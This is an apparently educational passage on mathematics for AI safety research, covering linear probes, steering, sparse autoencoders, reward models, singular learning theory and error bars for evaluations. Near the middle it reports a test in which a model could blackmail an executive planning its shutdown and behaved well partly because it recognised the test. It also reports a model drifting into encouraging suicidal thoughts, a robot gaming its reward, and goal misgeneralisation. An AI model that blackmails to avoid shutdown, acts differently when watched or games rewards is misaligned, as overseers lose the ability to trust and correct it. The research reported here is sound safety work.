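A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each number in its output is the dot product of one row with the input, which means that you multiply matching entries and add the results. Suppose the residual stream is (1, 2) and the layer's matrix is

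```
 1  −2
 1   1
```

1. The first row gives 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, and the second gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, so the output is (−3, 3).
2. The layer replaces negative numbers with zero, leaving (0, 3).
3. It adds this to the original vector, giving (1, 5). A real layer applies another matrix before adding.
4. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix gives every possible next token a score. If the row for "yes" is (1, 0) and the row for "no" is (0, 1), the scores are 1 and 5. The model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so "no" gets a probability of 98 percent.

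The dot product also measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero when they are at right angles. Transformers use dot products in attention, the step that moves information between tokens, to compute how much each token receives from the ones before it.

If u is a vector of length 1, the dot product h · u is the amount of h that lies along u. Multiplying u by that amount gives the projection of h onto u. Researchers remove a concept from an activation by subtracting the activation's projection onto the concept's direction.

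The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) turns every vector into a multiple of (1, 2), so its rank is 1. Attention is divided into many separate units called heads. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token and heads of 128 dimensions, the matrix a head uses to copy information has rank at most 128, so each head can move only a small part of the residual stream.

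The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, where either rotation may include a reflection. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches (1, 1) to three times its length and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The factors 3 and 1 are its singular values, and they show which inputs the matrix amplifies. Keeping only the larger singular value gives the closest matrix of rank 1, which has 1.5 in every entry. Researchers also apply the decomposition to tables of activations, after subtracting the average activation from each row. This method, called principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the activations vary most.

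### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction, and the projection onto that direction shows how strongly the concept is present. If so, a researcher can find the direction by comparing examples.

Suppose she records activations of (3, 5) and (5, 5) for two true statements, and (0, 1) and (2, 1) for two false ones. The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The true statements score 5.8 and 7 along u, and the false ones score 0.8 and 2. The midpoint between the averages scores 3.9, so she labels anything above 3.9 "true". This rule is a linear probe, and it labels a new activation of (2, 6) "true" because that activation scores 6.

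She can also use the direction for steering. Subtracting (3, 4) from the new activation gives (−1, 2), which scores 1 and so counts as false. Removing the direction completely, by subtracting the projection 6u = (3.6, 4.8), leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which scores 0, well inside the range for false statements. To make the activation ambiguous instead, she would have to set its score to 3.9.

Steering can be powerful but is unreliable. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that used steering vectors to control honesty, harmlessness and refusal without changing any weights. It also cites evidence that success often depends more on the examples used to compute the vector than on the model. It hypothesizes that a vector works reliably only if the two groups of activations are well separated.

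A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the next layer reads the activation only through the row (4, −3). The two true statements then give −3 and 5, and so do the two false ones. The probe classifies all four correctly, but the values the next layer receives don't distinguish true statements from false ones. Steering along (3, 4) has no effect either, since (4, −3) · (3, 4) = 0. To find out whether a network uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activation along it and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

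### More features than dimensions

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. A network can still store three features in it by placing them 120 degrees apart, at A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5.

| Active features | Activation | Readings along A, B, C | After replacing negatives with zero |
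|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it works only when few of the features are active at once. For example, a network can store three features in two dimensions as directions 120 degrees apart. One active feature then comes through at full strength, two equally active features each come through at half strength, and three cancel out.

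High-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. Take a fixed vector and a random one, both of length 1, in 4,096 dimensions. If we choose coordinates so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis, the dot product is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/4,096, and a typical coordinate is about 1/64 in size. Only about one random pair in seven billion would have a dot product larger than 0.1 in size.

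Interference from many features partly cancels, so the total grows with the square root of the number of active features. With 25 active features, the typical error in a reading is about 5/64, or 8 percent of a feature's full strength. With 4,096 active features, the typical error would equal a feature's full strength.

### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition makes features hard to find, because there are more of them than there are numbers in the activation and nobody has a list of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover them without labelled examples. It assumes that every activation h is roughly a sum of feature directions d, each multiplied by a strength f that is zero for most features:

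h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Multiplying h by one matrix and replacing negative entries with zero gives the strengths. Multiplying the strengths by a second matrix, which holds the directions, rebuilds h. Training only to minimise the squared error of the rebuilt h would not determine a unique set of strengths. In the plane above, A + B + C = 0, so the activation (1, 0) can be written as A, 2A + B + C or 3A + 2B + 2C, each with zero error.

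We want the explanation with the fewest active features. However, the number of active features changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope for training to follow. The sum of the strengths does have one, and it also favours the simplest answer here, since the three sums are 1, 4 and 7. This gives the objective

minimise ‖h − (f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

averaged over many activations. The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer features. Each direction must have length 1, or the autoencoder could escape the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

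The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of every feature. For example, if the true strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, the minimum of (1 − f)² + 0.2f is at f = 0.9. Newer designs reduce this error by keeping only the largest strengths or by using a threshold.

Absorption is a worse failure. Suppose "begins with A" and "apple" are separate features at right angles, each with strength 1. The penalty is 2 if the autoencoder represents them separately, but only √2, or about 1.4, if it uses a single direction that combines them. Training therefore favors folding the first letter into "apple", and the feature that seems to detect words beginning with A then fails to activate on that word. Larger autoencoders also tend to split one feature into several narrower ones, and it is unclear which version corresponds to a concept the network uses.

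### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Since nobody knows a network's true features, one way to judge an autoencoder is to test whether it helps with a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly using activations from the model Gemma 2 9B. Some probes used a small set of autoencoder features, and others used standard methods on the raw activations. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and then tested it on new examples.

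With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including autoencoder probes as an option slightly lowered average performance. In a direct comparison, autoencoder probes beat the standard ones on only 2.2 percent of datasets. Autoencoder probes gave no consistent advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

In one failure, a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) at detecting the phrase in English. On French translations it scored 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Anyone who trusted the label would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

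The features did reveal faults in datasets. One feature seemed to recognise AI-written text by its content, but it was responding mainly to punctuation, and the AI samples ended with a full stop more often. An ordinary probe led to the same discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues present their work as one data point, and probing tests only one use of autoencoders. A simple probe is still the better starting point for someone who already has labelled examples of what she is looking for. Autoencoders are more attractive when she doesn't know what to look for.

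### Directions for character traits

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used averages and principal components to study the characters that language models can play. The researchers had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. With five different instructions for each role, that made 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations for the rest.

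Between 4 and 19 principal components, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles. The largest component was very similar in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and reviewer, with the models' default assistant character close to the evaluator end. As with the truth probe, the researchers then took a difference of averages, subtracting the average of the roles from the average for the default assistant. They call the result the Assistant Axis.

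Steering away from the assistant end made models more willing to take on another identity completely, and stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Models also moved along the axis without steering. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

The proposed remedy, activation capping, changes an activation only when its projection falls outside the normal range. For example, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 onto the truth probe's direction u. That is 3 below a lower limit of 5, so capping adds 3u and gives (3.8, 3.4). Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre answers without degrading the models' abilities.

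Finer control of personality is harder. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work on the "Big Five" personality traits in which directions worked well as probes but less well as steering vectors. It also cites a finding that the directions for these traits are not independent. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.5, adding 4 units of one trait also adds 2 units to the reading for the other.

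### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

A probe finds only what its designer chose to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead found directions by calculating what an activation tends to make a model write, immediately or later. They used the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that shows how a small change in each input number affects each output number. For every layer, they averaged the Jacobian from that layer to the final residual stream over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying this average by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. They called this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

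One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, leaving everything at right angles to both directions unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

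These directions make up only a small part of a concept's representation. In another test, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and named it. The researchers built a vector for each concept by comparing averages, then split it into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part held 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder. A researcher who studied only the larger part would have missed the part that most affected the answer.

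The same work shows that a model can represent information without using it for a given task. When the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task was. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But when its task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have been getting the language from some other part of its activations. The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model broke lines of text at the right width, which requires keeping track of their length, the lens showed no numbers.

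Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens in a safety test in which an AI assistant could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

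This result is the most useful of the group for safety because it revealed a tendency that the unaltered test had hidden. However, the method covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not involve these directions. Most of the evidence comes from closed models, which outsiders cannot inspect, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open one.

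### Features that are not single directions

Some concepts, such as the months of the year, are cyclical. A straight line would put December and January at opposite ends, even though they are neighbours. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent months and days of the week as circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to do calendar arithmetic. On a circle of twelve months, adding four months is a rotation by 120 degrees, which a 2 by 2 matrix can perform.

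Curves can also help a model distinguish similar values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a model stores the number of characters in a line of text. The model represents the count along a rippling curve in several dimensions, which keeps neighbouring numbers more distinct than a straight line of the same overall size would.

This affects steering because January and July lie on opposite sides of the circle, so a straight path between them passes through the centre, which is equally far from every month. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports steering models along such curves by moving between the average positions of neighbouring values. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) concludes that purely linear representations are often an inadequate description, though its experiments cover only numerical tasks.

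The linear representation hypothesis is therefore too simple as a general rule, but it remains a good first approximation for concepts that are mostly present or absent. Curved representations require more linear algebra, because a researcher has to find the small subspace that contains the curve before studying its shape.

### From Helm's short entry to a basic requirement

In *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, Helm called linear algebra the foundation of quantum physics and of much probability theory, and added that it "even shows up in analyses of things like neural networks". The "even" suggests that he saw neural networks as a minor application. He hoped that the first self-modifying AI systems would be written in programming languages suited to machine-checked proofs. A safety researcher would then have read the program and its proofs, with little reason to study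 activations.

Nearly everyone who works with trained networks needs linear algebra, including people who evaluate models and want to know whether a good result depends on the model detecting that it is being tested. The safety researchers who don't need it are mainly those who work only on logic, decision theory or the theory of debate.

### Which parts of a linear algebra course to take

The essential topics are dot products, matrices as functions, subspaces, changes of basis, projection, least squares, rank, eigenvectors of symmetric matrices and the singular value decomposition. Many first courses leave out the singular value decomposition or reach it only in the final week, so students should check the syllabus. Students usually learn Jacobians in multivariable calculus. Proving results about superposition also requires some high-dimensional probability.

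Students can spend much less time computing determinants by hand, row-reducing large matrices and using Cramer's rule, which solves equations with determinants. Software does these calculations, and none of the methods above requires them. It is still worth knowing that a determinant measures how much a matrix scales volumes. Students can also leave the Jordan normal form, a way of simplifying matrices that lack enough eigenvectors, for later.

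Alex Turner, who later helped develop activation steering, worked through Sheldon Axler's textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right* while following Soares's guide, as he describes in *Becoming Stronger*, written under the pen name TurnTrout. The book is proof-based, leaves determinants until near the end, and covers little computation. A student who uses it should therefore also build a probe from two averages on a small open model, then remove the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change.

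## Machine learning and learning theory: what training produces and what can be guaranteed about it

Machine learning is the study of how examples or rewards produce a network's weights, and learning theory is the mathematics of how well a learner will do on cases it has not seen. Safety researchers need both because networks with different weights can fit the same examples but behave differently on other inputs. Developers want to know in advance which network training will produce, but so far researchers can prove this only under assumptions that real AI systems don't meet.

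### Gradient descent and backpropagation

The derivative of a function is its slope, the change in the output per unit of a tiny change in the input. The derivative of w² is 2w, so at w = 3, raising w by 0.001 raises w² by about 0.006. A function of many weights has a slope for each one, which you find by holding the others still. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent moves the weights a small step the other way:

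new w = w − step size × slope

The toy network in the introduction had one weight w, an input of 2 and a desired output of 6. Its squared error, or loss, is (2w − 6)², and the slope of the loss is 8w − 24. With a step size of 0.05, the first step raised w from 1 to 1.8 and cut the loss from 16 to 5.76. At 1.8 the slope is −9.6, so a second step raises w by 0.48 to 2.28 and cuts the loss to 2.07.

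Each step removes 40 percent of the remaining distance to the right answer, 3. With a step size of 0.3, w would jump from 1 to 5.8 and then to −0.92, getting further from 3 each time.

The chain rule extends this to networks with several layers. If one quantity affects a second and the second affects a third, you multiply the two slopes to get the slope of the third with respect to the first. Suppose a network multiplies the input 2 by weight a, then multiplies the result by weight b. With a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 4.

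1. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (4 − 6) = −4.
2. The weight b multiplies a middle value of 2, so its slope is −4 × 2 = −8.
3. The middle value reaches the output through b, so its slope is also −4 × 2 = −8.
4. The weight a multiplies the input, 2, so its slope is −8 × 2 = −16.

Backpropagation computes the gradient from the last layer to the first, with each layer reusing the result from the layer after it. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, however many weights there are. Nudging each weight to measure its effect would take a separate run per weight. Developers usually use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is noisy but quick to compute.

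Any a and b whose product is 3, such as 1 and 3 or 2 and 1.5, give the right output here. All these pairs compute the same function, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. In a large network, some of the solutions that fit the training data compute different functions.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right answers. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The value V of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it acts as well as possible, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

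V(state) = the largest value, over all actions, of [reward + γ × V(next state)]

If chance affects the next state, you use the average of V over the possibilities.

Suppose a robot looks after a room that is either clean or dirty. It gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the room clean, and γ is 0.9. In a clean room it can wait or empty its dust bag onto the floor. In a dirty room it can wait or clean.

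1. If the robot waits in a clean room forever, V(clean) = 1 + 0.9 × V(clean), so V(clean) = 10.
2. Cleaning a dirty room is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while waiting for one step first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. So V(dirty) = 10.
3. Emptying the bag in a clean room is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is less than 10, so waiting is better.

The best policy is to clean a dirty room and then leave it alone, as the designer wanted.

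Now the designer adds a bonus for each mess the robot cleans up, hoping it will learn faster. With a bonus of 1, emptying the bag and cleaning up afterwards is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which is less than the 10 from waiting, so the robot still waits. With a bonus of 1.2, it is worth 0.9 × 11.2 = 10.08, and the best policy is to keep dirtying the room and cleaning it forever. The room is then clean only half the time, and the value of a clean room under the original reward falls from 10 to about 4.7.

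A better learning algorithm would not help, because the robot has solved the problem correctly for the reward it was given. A penalty of 1.2 for emptying the bag would prevent the trick, but the designer would have to anticipate it.

### Reward models and the people behind them

Nobody can write a formula for how good an answer to an arbitrary question is. Developers instead show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model that gives each answer a score r. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

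P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent probability of being chosen over the other. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent probability, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then use the scores as the reward when they train a language model.

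The formula assumes that each answer has a single quality score, that people judge it with random errors, and that they make fewer errors when the gap is large. Real preferences can break all of these assumptions. Suppose people prefer A to B two times out of three, B to C two times out of three, and C to A two times out of three. Each gap would have to be ln 2, or about 0.69, but gaps around a loop must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score. The model would also give two answers the same score if half the population strongly preferred one and half strongly preferred the other, which hides a disagreement that a developer should know about.

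Errors that raters share are more dangerous because more data doesn't average them out. If most raters miss a subtle mistake in a long, confident answer, the reward model learns to reward such answers. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that people chose the longer answer in 56 to 63 percent of comparisons in public datasets, and that reward models turned this mild tendency into a strong one.

They also trained their own reward model and tested it on pairs of better and worse answers. It picked the better answer 87.6 percent of the time when that answer was also longer or more elaborately formatted. When the worse answer was longer or more elaborately formatted, accuracy fell to 42.4 percent, which is worse than chance.

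### A guarantee from a few hundred examples

Statistical learning theory asks how many examples a learner needs before success on them is good evidence of success on new cases. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set H of hypotheses (possible rules), and at least one of them is always right. We want to be able to say, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every hypothesis that fits all m examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. It is enough to have

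m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The proof is short.

1. A hypothesis that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time gets m independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
3. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives the formula.

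For about a million hypotheses (2^20), an error rate of 5 percent and 99 percent confidence, m is (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.05, or about 370 examples. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only 14 more.

The first step of the proof works only if the examples come from the same source as the later cases. Levine gives the example of a video game agent trained on levels where the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to move right instead of to reach the coin. Moving right works on every new level of that kind, so the guarantee holds for those levels. When researchers moved the coin, the agent kept its skill at the game but pursued the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

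Adding a few unusual levels might not be enough. If the coin is somewhere else in 1 out of 1,000 levels, a training set of 370 levels has a 69 percent chance of including none of them. Levine lists a one-dimensional version of the game as an open problem. Nobody can yet calculate how likely gradient descent is to produce the shortcut in a two-layer network, even one that is only two units wide.

The formula is also far too weak for large networks. ResNet18, a standard image classifier, has about 11 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, there are 2^352,000,000 possible settings, so the formula requires about 5 billion examples. Researchers often train this network on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and it classifies new images well.

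More refined ways of counting don't solve this problem on their own. Levine cites experiments in which large networks fitted their training examples perfectly even after researchers replaced the labels with random noise. Such a network can only guess on new cases. A bound that depends only on what the network can represent must also hold when the labels are noise, so it cannot explain why the same network does well on real labels. An explanation has to take into account the solution that training finds.

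*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) concludes that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, so standard tests are not enough to establish how they will behave elsewhere.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures the size of the region around a solution where the loss stays nearly as low. For example, the losses w² and w⁴ are both zero at w = 0. The loss w² is at most ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). For w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), which is longer when ε is less than 1.

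| Allowed loss ε | Length for w² | Length for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

The exponents 1/2 and 1/4 show how quickly the range of acceptable weights shrinks as the allowed loss ε decreases. With many weights, this range becomes a region whose volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the coefficient as the exponent λ for the region around a particular solution. Halving an already small allowed loss takes about λ more bits of precision in the weights.

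If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ is d/2. A direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing to λ. In the network with weights a and b, the loss stays at zero along the curve ab = 3 and rises only as you move away from it, so λ is 1/2 even though there are two weights. A smaller λ means a simpler solution, in the sense that the data constrain the weights in fewer directions.

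Algebraic geometry is needed where sets of solutions cross. If the desired output were 0, the loss would be proportional to a²b², which is zero along both axes. Near the point where the axes meet, the loss is shaped like neither a bowl nor a smooth valley. When the loss is a product of powers, λ is the smallest value that any factor would give alone. For a²b⁴, one of Lau and colleagues' examples, λ is 1/4, the value for b⁴.

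Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable changes of variables can bring very general functions into this form. For example, substituting b = ac turns a² + b² into a²(1 + c²). The second factor is never zero, so only a² affects the exponent. Alone, a² would give an exponent of 1/2, but the substitution also shrinks areas near a = 0, which raises the exponent to 1. This agrees with the direct calculation, since a² + b² ≤ ε describes a disc of area πε.

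Watanabe's main theorem is about Bayesian learners, which spread probability over all settings of the weights instead of choosing one. After n examples, such a learner in effect compares regions by

n × loss + λ × ln n

and favours the region with the lowest total. Suppose solution A has λ = 10, and solution B has λ = 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. A wins as long as 0.01n is less than 40 ln n. At about 43,000 examples, the learner switches to B. Researchers hope that transitions of this kind explain why real networks sometimes acquire an ability suddenly.

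Ordinary training is not Bayesian. Levine calls it a central open question whether gradient descent favours the same solutions.

### Measuring the coefficient in real networks

Nobody can work out λ by hand for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start from the trained weights and repeatedly take a gradient step, add random noise and pull the weights back towards the start. The estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by n / ln n. You can check the idea on the simple cases. If w has probability density proportional to e^(−τw²), the average of τw² is 1/2, and with w⁴ in place of w² it is 1/4.

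Sampling is harder in millions of dimensions. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact learning coefficient for any polynomial in two variables, and notes that without known values it is hard to tell whether a sampler has run long enough. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on networks without nonlinear steps, where the exact value is known for models of up to about 100 million weights. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning the sampler can improve the policy it is supposed to measure.

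The estimates do track some things people care about. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 with larger steps or smaller batches, the estimate fell and accuracy on new images rose, even where the training loss was close to zero either way. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) found that Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights were harder to compress when their estimates were higher, as the theory predicts, though nobody knows the true coefficients of models this large.

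Wang and colleagues used the same kind of sampling to repair their reward model. They estimated how giving each training comparison more weight would change the model's loss on the easy and hard test pairs. They then reweighted the data to favour performance on the hard pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent on the hard pairs but fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent on the easy ones, and the overall score barely changed.

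The model also got much worse at judging answers to requests that touch on safety but deserve a helpful reply. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to a small class of training comparisons. The target came from the same benchmark that measured the improvement, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points. The experiment shows that the sampling method has practical uses, but it doesn't test whether solutions with a small λ are safer.

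*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) provides the most direct check on what the coefficient measures. It studies how Pythia-1B matches brackets, ranking the model's 144 components by their estimated coefficients and by the effect of removing each one. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on natural text.

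Their other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, so it no longer measured the region around the trained solution. When they kept the sampler close enough to preserve the model's predictions, ordinary curvature, the w² part of the loss, accounted for nearly all of the estimate. At one representative setting, the fourth-power correction was about 0.03 percent. The estimate also kept growing as they changed the sampling temperature, instead of levelling off. These results cover only one model and one task, but they suggest that researchers should compare the coefficient with simpler measures of curvature before attributing a discovery to it.

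Even a proof that gradient descent tends to find solutions with a small λ would not show that training is safe. "Move right" may well be a simpler solution than "find the coin", and training would then tend to produce the wrong goal. As Levine notes, nothing in singular learning theory implies that training will find the intended solution. The theory is a serious attempt to explain which solutions training finds, but it can't yet certify that a system is safe.

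### Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, wants guarantees for agents as well as predictors. *Agent Foundations*, from MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, describes her aim as a mathematical theory of approximately rational agents with limited computing power. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she hopes to use this theory to prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. Theorems of this kind often bound an agent's regret, the reward it loses by having to learn about its environment instead of knowing it from the start.

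The real world is too complicated for any of an agent's hypotheses to be exactly right. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, addresses this by letting a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case. Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and another with a probability of exactly 0.5. The agent picks the second, because the first guarantees only 0.4. A Bayesian who considers every value in the range equally likely estimates a 0.65 chance of a payout from the first machine and picks that one.

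The work requires learning theory, control theory, algorithmic information theory, measure theory and the geometry of convex sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a worst-case advantage for such agents, but the programme is far from proving a theorem about a deployed language model.

### Which parts of the courses to take

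A student needs the parts of calculus that cover derivatives, partial derivatives, the chain rule, gradients, and the matrices of first and second derivatives. Integrals matter mainly for probability. A student can leave long lists of integration techniques and the theorems of Green and Stokes for later.

Someone who plans to run experiments should take a full course in deep learning with programming assignments, and enough reinforcement learning to cover the Bellman equation and policy gradient methods. One week of learning theory is enough to understand the assumptions behind a good test score. The Fields Institute course has a similar balance, with one week on the theory of deep learning and another on how developers train language models, including reward models. An experimenter doesn't need algebraic geometry, even to use an existing estimator of λ, but should first try the estimator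 on a case with a known answer.

A theorist needs the whole learning theory course. Its central topics are the finite bound, regret, and the VC dimension, which replaces ln|H| when there are infinitely many hypotheses. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Real analysis and measure theory come next. People who want to prove results in singular learning theory should learn to resolve singularities in polynomials of two or three variables before deciding whether to take a full course in algebraic geometry.

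Theorists should also train a few small networks themselves. The network with weights a and b is a good first choice because a working sampler should return a value close to 1/2 for it.

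## Statistics: measuring what AI systems do

Statistics is the study of what a sample shows about the larger group it came from. Nobody can yet prove how a trained network will behave on new inputs, so developers give it test questions and count its successes and failures. The score is an estimate, and statistics provides ways to calculate how far off it may be. The standard formulas cover only the error from a limited sample, so they don't help if the test contains the wrong questions or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

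### The error in a test score

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 70 percent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A different sample would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a score p on n independent questions, each either right or wrong, the standard error is

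√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Here that is about 6 points, so the interval runs from 64 to 76 percent. If researchers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the model's true score. They would need four times as many questions to halve the interval's width.

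Test questions are often not independent. A reading test may have five questions on each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong. If the 200 questions came from 40 passages, and the model always got a passage's questions all right or all wrong, the test would contain only 40 independent results. The interval would then extend 14 points on either side. Most tests fall between this extreme and full independence. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test and raised it by only 10 percent on another.

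Asking a model each of 200 questions ten times averages out the randomness in its answers, but not the luck of which questions are on the test, so it isn't equivalent to asking 2,000 independent questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, repetition can reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by at most two thirds.

### Comparing models

Suppose a second model scores 64 percent on the same 200 questions. If we treat the scores as separate samples, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the models could be equally good.

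A paired comparison uses the difference between the two models' scores on each question. Suppose the models differ on only 24 questions, with the first right on 18 and the second right on the other 6. The interval then narrows to 4.7 points either side, so it runs from 1.3 to 10.7 and excludes zero. Pairing works because the same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Miller calculates that, even with pairing, detecting a 3-point difference 80 percent of the time takes about 969 independent questions under plausible assumptions, far more than the 164 in HumanEval, a popular coding test.

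Making many comparisons can be just as misleading, and Miller's recommendations don't include a correction for it. When two models are equally good, a 95 percent interval for their difference wrongly excludes zero 5 percent of the time. Over 20 independent comparisons of equally good models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 is allowed an error rate of 0.25 percent.

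Picking the model with the highest test score causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer gives ten versions of a model separate 200-question tests, and each version has a true score of 70 percent. The highest of the ten scores will average about 75 percent. She can get an unbiased score by testing the top-scoring version again on new questions.

### What zero failures can show

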